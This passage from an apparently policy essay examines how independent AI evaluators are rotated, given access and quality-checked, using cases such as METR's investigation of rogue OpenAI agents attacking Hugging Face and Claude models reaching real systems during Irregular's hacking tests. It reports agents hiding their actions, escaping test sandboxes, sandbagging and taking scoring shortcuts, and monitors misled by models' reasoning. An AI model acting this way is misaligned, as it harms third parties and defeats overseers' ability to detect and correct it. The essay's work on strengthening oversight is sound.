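From 2006 Italy also made lead partners step down after six years, which let Horton and colleagues separate the effect of changing partners from that of changing firms. The accounting-based signs of poor auditing they measured fell by 26% to 36% when a new partner took over. They found no further improvement from a change of firm after allowing for the change of partner. The response of share prices to reported earnings suggested that investors valued a new partner but saw a new firm as a net cost.

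Horton and colleagues suggest that firm rotation may be unnecessary if partners rotate, or that partners may be strict because they know another firm will eventually take over and could expose whatever they let pass. Italy never rotated partners without also rotating firms, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The second would also help explain why new partners made a difference in Italy but not in the United States.

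Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015) reviewed the research on firm rotation in *The audit mandatory rotation rule* and concluded that it had not shown that the benefits outweigh the costs. An institute belonging to the audit firm EY published the review. EY would lose long-standing clients under such a rule, but the later Italian results don't contradict the review's conclusion.

Rotation also does little if the client can choose another lenient auditor. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common.

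### Changing people or changing organisations in AI

Changing the people within an evaluating organisation breaks up friendships and habits, and brings in someone who did not write the last report. The organisation keeps its tools and records, but it also keeps its interest in future work. Changing the organisation limits that interest. In the earlier example with invented figures, a harsh report reduced an evaluator's expected future engagements by four. If a rule allowed it only two more engagements with that developer, the same report would reduce them by about three-quarters of one engagement.

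When an evaluator has enough qualified staff, it makes sense to replace the people doing the work before replacing the organisation. The Italian evidence links the gains to new partners, and the organisation loses little knowledge. In a two-person nonprofit, replacing the people effectively means replacing the organisation.

The five-year limit would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. Device inspections normally happen every two years, so an investigator who makes every visit makes the third about four years after the first. An AI evaluator could test a third model from the same developer within a year. Nobody knows whether evaluators grow complacent with the number of visits or with time spent with the same people. Embedded evaluators accumulate both quickly, so a limit of about two years seems more sensible for them than five. A remote tester who rarely meets the developer's staff could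 probably stay longer.

Developers could use rotation to remove a strict evaluator early. A fixed term would prevent this, but a complete ban on early changes would go too far. Gipper and colleagues found that when an audit partner left early without an ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion, the client was more likely to have to correct the last accounts that partner had audited, so some of those partners probably deserved to be replaced. A developer or evaluator that ends a term early should have to publish the reason, so that readers can judge whether the evaluator was careless or just inconvenient to the developer.

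A small pool of evaluators makes it harder to rotate organisations but doesn't rule it out. If only two organisations could test for biological risks, each could cover three of the six main developers, and they could swap developers one at a time over a few years. Each would know that the other would later inspect its work. But they might also go easy on each other, since the one being criticised could do the same to its critic at the next swap. If only one organisation is qualified, it can rotate only its staff until others are ready.

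### Combining new and returning evaluators

A developer could keep one standing evaluator and add a newcomer for each major model. The standing evaluator would repeat the same tests with the same settings so that models can be compared, and the newcomer would choose its own methods. They should write separate reports. In the factory study, a team counted as returning if even one member had been to the factory before, and the results were similar for teams of two or more. Adding a new colleague may therefore not be enough to offset a returning auditor's influence, though the study did not separate mixed teams from those in which everyone had returned.

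This design quickly runs out of newcomers. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members. If one became the standing evaluator and the developer released four major models a year, the other eleven would all have had a turn in less than three years, and far fewer than eleven could test for any particular risk. After that, a "newcomer" would have to be an organisation returning after a couple of years away. Each one would also take up the developer's staff time while it learned the systems. A newcomer that hoped to become the standing evaluator would have a reason to please whoever appoints the standing evaluator, so the developer should not make that appointment.

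Staggered terms suit embedded teams better. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic every six months, each would stay for 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience there. The published version of the American study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, supports gradual change, because the transition seemed more disruptive when several members of an audit team started with a new client together.

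Over three years, METR would need 16 people, about a third of its staff, to fill those six places if nobody returned. Replacing one person every six months would reduce this to 11, but each would stay for three years. METR would also have to pay for some overlap if newcomers shadowed the people they were replacing. Tapestry Networks' *Audit firm retendering and rotation* recommends a similar overlap when a company changes audit firms, along with a review of the old firm's working papers.

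A handover file can preserve some of what the outgoing evaluator knows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has an article on such files for financial audits. For an AI evaluation, the file would need to contain:

- the test code, prompts, tools and computing budget, so that the successor can reproduce the old scores
- the raw results
- the access the evaluator asked for, and any the developer refused
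- the flaws the developer promised to fix
- the areas the evaluator did not examine.

The last item may be the most useful, because the successor can start there. Preparing the file also takes time away from testing, and two days would be a tenth of a 20-day evaluation.

Existing contracts could hinder the handover. For example, an evaluator bound by the stricter of OpenAI's published confidentiality terms could not pass its results to a successor without permission. Developers would need to agree to the handover at the start, before they knew what the file would contain. Evaluators may object too, because they fear their private test questions will leak. They could hand over the questions under the same security rules that protect the model.

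A new evaluator can also pick up the outgoing evaluator's blind spots from the file. If it reads the old conclusions first, it may be swayed by them, like the students in the experiments on advice, and may search only where the last evaluator searched. It could receive the tools and access notes on the first day, but the old conclusions only after writing its own list of what to test. That would still leave it time to check the old conclusions.

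## Who controls access, staff and publication

METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still decided which dates METR could examine, how long its researchers could stay and which non-public details they had to leave out of their report. A developer can influence what an evaluator reports without paying it or asking it to change a finding. For example, if the developer limits an investigation to a few weeks in summer, an honest report can still omit what happened in spring.

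### Producing facts and judging them

How much this control matters depends on the evaluator's job. In his notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that he thinks people often confuse. Some assessors produce facts, for example by testing what a model can do. Others analyse existing evidence and judge how much risk it implies. METR has done both. Its staff member produced facts by red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR judged evidence supplied by Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

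Shlegeris suspects the two jobs need different skills and doubts that any one organisation should do both. He also thinks that once the risks become serious, outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with most coming from the developers. If so, much of an outside evaluator's work will be judging what a developer has handed over.

Evaluators who run their own tests need access to the model, computing power and time. A developer can restrict all three, but it will struggle to dismiss a dangerous ability that the evaluators find anyway. Evaluators who review existing evidence have to worry about what has been left out. Employees can often tell them, so a developer that chooses which employees they meet has considerable influence over their conclusions.

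Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and will probably look for a milder term. If an assessor reports that a model completed 12 of 20 tasks, readers only have to believe a statement of fact, but if it reports that the risk looks low for reasons it cannot disclose, they also have to trust its judgement. The withheld information sometimes belongs to the developer and sometimes to the assessor, which may not want to publish its test questions.

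Assessors can learn more when they use private evidence, because a developer will show them things that it would never publish. But a redaction can remove the grounds for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the report.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its work after the July attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR investigated. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began a two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about how it had compiled the data. It invited them for two more days in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of records, because they had noted gaps in their second draft.

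METR says the extra data greatly strengthened its report. But the original plan was for two days, and the later visits were at OpenAI's invitation. Without those invitations, METR would have had a third of the time and fewer records.

The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The answer is worth knowing, but it could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

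METR's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July.

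OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the weeks when the trouble began.

Even within the agreed dates, there was far too much to read. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiments that had led to the attack.

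These assistants were not very reliable. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the assistants, and called the AI analysis "very credulous". Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the assistants' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researchers themselves warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

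The AI analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. A donor could have paid for the credits, but only OpenAI could raise the limits on how quickly the researchers could query its model, which it did at their request. More days on site might have helped more than the credits or the higher limits, because the researchers could have read more of the material themselves.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR's opening statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, has a similar statement. This safeguard is useful and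 easy to provide, since readers who find a gap in the evidence otherwise cannot tell whether it matters.

METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system at about the same time, but their review lacked this safeguard. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

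During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. METR says this pressure affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

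METR took no fee, yet it has acknowledged softening its handling of the report, at least at the margins, to protect future access. The influence seems to have been modest, since METR still told the public that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a finding that must have been unwelcome at OpenAI. But emphasis and tone affect how journalists and legislators read a 91-page document, and outsiders can't compare the published version with the one METR would have written if it never needed OpenAI's help again.

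Shlegeris says that Redwood is mostly free of this bind because it could survive losing its official relationships with developers, though it would not want to. That makes organisations like Redwood useful partners in an investigation, provided they have an equal say in the final text.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Hugging Face investigators also relied on people inside OpenAI. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues who also worked on safety, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

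OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

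The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

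Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

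Both sides' accounts suggest that contact with outside safety organisations played some part. They disagree about whether that contact broke a rule and whether it was the real reason. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, and Mowshowitz points out that it hasn't said whether it told the researchers what the further breach was. Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this record. A company does need to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and few developers would let evaluators in without that power.

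The effect on the remaining staff may matter more to evaluators than the true reason. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know what is safe to tell METR, so it is prudent to say as little as possible. Wang drew the same lesson for her former colleagues. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what its designated contacts may share, which would also make a real breach easier to prove.

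The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though Korbak was unimpressed by the terms.

### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four arrangements differ a good deal. Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement, along with Apollo Research's account of its terms. Transluce published its terms three days before the announcement.

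| Evaluator | Subject | Size of the first phase | Main limits | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to and can withhold some material | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | Less access than METR had proposed | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
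| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo Research has the most time. Six people working for about 85 days come to roughly 510 working days, compared with 18 in the Hugging Face investigation. They will examine four claims:

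1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the company's control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Specific claims like these are easier to disprove than a general assurance that the models are safe. But the access covers only these claims, for particular models and periods, so Apollo Research might find signs of another problem and lack the records to investigate it.

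Transluce's six weeks start in early December and run over Christmas and New Year, which leaves fewer than 30 working days. Its staff will see a handful of models, including the chain of thought, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI therefore has to consider how a refusal will look, although publication doesn't give Transluce a right to access.

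METR and Transluce take no fee from OpenAI, but this doesn't formally reduce the company's control. For example, OpenAI still approves each member of Transluce's team.

**Contact with employees.** OpenAI selects the employees who may talk to Apollo Research, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know if an employee raised a concern about the company with an evaluator, and few people are likely to try after the October dismissals.

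**Attestation.** Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo Research can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

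This rule is defensible, because a single employee may be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. But evaluators most need an employee's account when nobody kept a record. A request for confirmation may also let the company work out who talked.

**Withholding and redaction.** OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material or request redactions merely because the content is unfavourable. Evaluators will find that promise hard to enforce, because damaging documents will often also contain intellectual property. The right to explain how a redaction affects the conclusions is probably more useful than the promise.

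Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, and can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Both sets of terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts.

**Internal models.** Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under the agreement it cannot publish results about any such model. This is a serious gap because the model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the same rule would have kept much of METR's report from the public.

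**Disputes.** If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, presumably including those on internal models, so at least one body with some power over the company will know what is withheld from the public. But no one outside OpenAI's own structure can overrule a refusal.

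### Whether this is the access that Altman promised

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She values interviews because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Korbak, by then a former employee, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

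Apollo Research also wants more access than it got. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo believes a fully independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including any data, logs and documents that would help if a developer tried to hide something unfavourable. The article also cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, on why this access matters. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, he says, only someone with the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

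In October, METR had described what it would want for an assessment of the worst a developer's agents might plausibly do. In the proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

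Under the agreement, METR can query saved versions of the model from the chosen run and read records of training, tests and monitoring. Within those limits, it decides what to look for and can run its own experiments. This access should be enough to find bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Without the training code, METR will find it harder to establish why the behaviour arose, a question that the Hugging Face agreement also left out. METR published a second proposal in October, on testing monitoring systems, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of that kind.

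Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can offer more. Six METR researchers have internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, and METR can describe what it had to remove and say whether it agrees. So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms.

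OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, said evaluators are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the safety claims being tested.

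This argument has some merit, since a team with six weeks and one clear question may find out more than a team that has access to everything but no time to read it. There is also no agreed standard yet, although OpenAI could have drawn on the evaluators' open letter and METR's proposals, which were already public, and on a precedent Anthropic had set a month earlier. But none of this explains why evaluators should have to involve OpenAI before listening to an employee who isn't on the list.

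OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that relies on broader access, but they have not settled the details. They will presumably do so at about the time OpenAI reads the first report. Transluce would be in a stronger position if they had agreed on the terms of the second assessment before it started writing that report.

Evaluators also have to decide what to conclude when a developer refuses a request. Shlegeris points out that if they simply make their best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by refusing. But if they mark the developer down for every refusal, outsiders can't take the assessment at face value, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed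 so little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

An evaluator that is denied evidence can publish two conclusions, its best estimate and the worst case that the missing evidence would allow. If Transluce judged a risk to be low but could not rule out a high one because OpenAI had refused to share a set of transcripts, OpenAI could narrow the gap between the two conclusions by handing over the transcripts.

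## Checking the quality of the evaluators' work

An evaluator can have no conflicts of interest, full access and complete control over its report, and still be wrong. If its test is broken or its search is poor, it may find no problems, and readers can easily mistake that for good news. In 2026, several developers discovered that hacking tests built by Irregular, the security company, had a serious fault that neither Irregular nor its clients had noticed for months.

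### Simulations with a live internet connection

Anthropic disclosed the first cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During tests of their hacking skills, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

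OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents in Irregular's tests, and both blamed a misconfigured test environment, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes Irregular as saying that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Google also confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test. Four competing developers therefore had incidents in tests run by the same contractor.

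Anthropic first found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It admits that it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and sampling is a poor way to find failures this rare. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

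### Who ran the tests and who should have contained them

Anthropic says that Irregular built the evaluations and that Anthropic regularly ran them before releasing models. Anthropic supplied the prompt with the false statement about internet access, and Irregular's environment had the open connection.

Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. Either could have discovered it by checking the network before the tests, monitoring them as they ran, or reading more of the logs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that leaves open which company should have made sure the network was sealed.

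Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, does not settle this either. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional and blames "human oversight" for a fictional company name that matched a real website. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its clients. Most likely, each company relied on the other to get the containment right, but neither has said so.

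The two companies also describe the scale of the problem differently. Irregular traces it to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. Irregular gave no total, and The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. UK AISI, which had an incident of its own that summer, published the number of incidents, the models involved and the detection times.

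Irregular's business ties may help explain how it communicated afterwards, though not the open connection itself, which helped nobody. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government. Irregular published its own account only after the affected clients had commented, and its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), praised Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". An evaluator that depends on a few clients has a reason to be discreet about mistakes they share. Such discretion makes it harder for outsiders to learn how far a fault has spread.

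### What changed in supervision

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it says it has resumed them and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision.
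- Confirm that the model can complete the task without going outside the permitted area.
- Tell the model what it may and may not access, as an instruction.
- Monitor the test continuously, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic has since described these as requirements for its partners. Its August post states no contract terms and no penalty for ignoring the requirements, so outsiders can't tell how binding they are.

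Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, told Calcalist in *We still have a lot to improve* that more research was needed on tools to prevent damage. Speed may be part of the problem, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Reviewing just 1,000 of them for ten minutes each would take one person about 167 hours. Longer deadlines would help, but the developer usually sets the release date.

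Irregular argues that a test sealed off from the internet may underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet. But giving a model access is also risky. A Claude model that UK AISI had intentionally connected to the internet took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic now wants to work with evaluators on any test of an unreleased model that needs internet access, to see whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong. This is a sensible precaution, though it gives the developer another say in how outsiders test its models.

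### What a failed search proves

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

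The second search deserves more trust than the first, partly because it was much larger and partly because it found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. But those four may have been the easiest to detect, so the search could still have missed others.

The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Suppose two evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in a model. If they work independently, they will both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance of such a flaw should lower that to about 29% after one clean report and 14% after two.

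Shared methods weaken this reassurance. Suppose two evaluators each find 60% of flaws, but the methods they share cannot detect 30% of flaws. Each must then find about 86% of the detectable flaws. If their misses among those are independent, together they will miss about 31% of all flaws, nearly twice the 16% they would miss if they were fully independent. A third evaluator with the same methods would reduce this only to about 30%. If two evaluators always found the same flaws, they would together miss 40%, the same as one evaluator alone.

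This is a reason to choose a second evaluator for its different methods, even if it is slightly less skilled than the alternative. For the same reason, if Irregular had given Anthropic and Meta each a clean report, readers should not have counted the two reports as independent evidence about the quality of Irregular's tests.

### Which checks catch which mistakes

Published methods let readers judge whether an evaluator looked hard enough and in the right places. Future of Life Institute (2026) cites METR's warning that its test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Readers could then give the result less weight. But evaluators can describe only what they know, so Irregular's clients could have published their methods in full and still described the tests as sealed.

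An outside body could test how well an evaluator finds flaws by planting known weaknesses in some versions of a model and counting how many the evaluator finds. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If an evaluator finds six out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A developer that wants a particular evaluator to look good should not plant the flaws itself.

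Anthropic has done something similar with its own tests. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then ran it through simulated hacking exercises. The model behaved much worse than Anthropic's ordinary models, so the exercises could detect at least that kind of misconduct. However, Anthropic's earlier tests had not shown how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave, because they had never combined mixed signals about whether an exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Planted flaws show only whether an evaluator can find the kinds of problem someone thought to plant.

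Re-running a test catches scoring errors and results that depended on luck. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, notes that the same input can produce different outputs, so one run cannot verify an AI system. Anthropic learned this from one of its own incidents, in which a research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring in July, but when it later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued attacking.

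Re-running a test may not reproduce a rare failure. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000. A re-run in the same faulty environment will also repeat the fault, so the third party needs to rebuild the test from its description as well as run the original code. If the two versions give different results, the description is incomplete or one version has a mistake.

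Peer reviewers can find weak reasoning without running any tests. Woodward noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching company name: a failed check, an obscure website, and the fact that people can register new websites after evaluators design a test. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. But a report can be well argued even when the test behind it is broken.

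Inspecting the evaluator is the most direct way to catch a fault like Irregular's. An inspector could ask for proof that the network was sealed, test the connection, and check who approved the setup. Inspections also show whether staff follow their own procedures when a deadline is close. They cost more than peer review, and the inspector needs access to confidential models and test questions.

Evaluators increasingly use AI to check transcripts, but the transcripts can mislead it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. METR's AI assistants had a similar weakness in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators could help measure the problem by comparing a sample of the AI's verdicts with those of human reviewers, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation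 and Science recommends for automated scoring.

METR's review of the Anthropic incidents will combine several of these checks. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR. These terms are much better than at OpenAI, where METR had six days, but a review of Anthropic's records and staff may reveal less about what went wrong inside Irregular.

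### AEF-1 and OpenAI's guide

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, mainly covers the conditions under which evaluators work, such as pay, access and recusal. These conditions can give evaluators the freedom to do good work, but meeting them doesn't show that the work is good. An evaluator could follow every rule and still run a test that was accidentally connected to the internet.

The forum has no legal power, so its standard binds an evaluator only if the evaluator adopts it or a contract requires it. A developer could make compliance a condition of hiring, but then the developer would also decide whether to overlook a breach.

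OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), deals more with method. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Each needs a different setup. A comparison should give every model the same tasks and budget, while a test of a model's best performance should use the tools that suit that model.

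The token limit in a test can change a model's score considerably. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the model was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound, which is fair because readers might otherwise mistake the score for the most the model can do.

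OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for five problems:

- The model found a shortcut to a high score.
- It refused to do the task.
- It had already seen the answers.
- The task was faulty or impossible.
- The model deliberately underperformed.

Shortcuts can make a large difference to a model's measured ability. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when Apollo Research gave it a reason to do badly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

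An evaluator who followed this advice would be more likely to notice a task with no permitted solution. The guide doesn't cover isolating tests from the internet, and it sets no rules on independence. OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own programming tool. A common baseline makes results easier to compare, but evaluators who do little beyond it will tend to miss the same things.

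OpenAI presents the guide as recommendations, and nobody enforces it. Nobody enforces the best-practice guidance from the international network of government institutes either. That guidance also leaves out red-teaming and tests of AI agents, including the kind of test that went wrong at Irregular.

### ISO standards and who enforces them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory that follows it must be impartial and competent, validate methods it has developed itself, and keep records that would allow someone to repeat its work. It must also monitor the quality of its results. It can do this with blind samples, whose correct answers the testers don't know, much like planting flaws for evaluators to find. Where possible, it should also compare its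 results with those of other laboratories, which is similar to using a second evaluator.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, inspect laboratories rather than ISO doing so itself, and they can suspend or withdraw a laboratory's accreditation. But accreditation is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it, and it covers only the kinds of test that the accreditation body has assessed. Accreditation for ordinary software testing, for example, would not show that a laboratory could test a frontier model for biological risks.

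A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against it. Those requirements build on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certifiers from selling management-system consulting and requires them to wait two years before certifying a system whose internal audits they carried out. The company still chooses and pays its certifier. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers too, but a company can also hire one that has no accreditation, so a reader needs to check who issued a certificate and whether they are accredited.

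Certification to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about procedures. It doesn't show whether a particular model is safe or a particular test worked. Anthropic has this certification, yet it admits that its efforts to contain and monitor its models missed outside evaluations "above all".

An accreditation scheme for frontier AI evaluators would need more detailed criteria than now exist. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a draft for an international standard on AI testing, but intends it as a broad framework without specific instructions on methods. NIST says the field is changing too quickly for such instructions.

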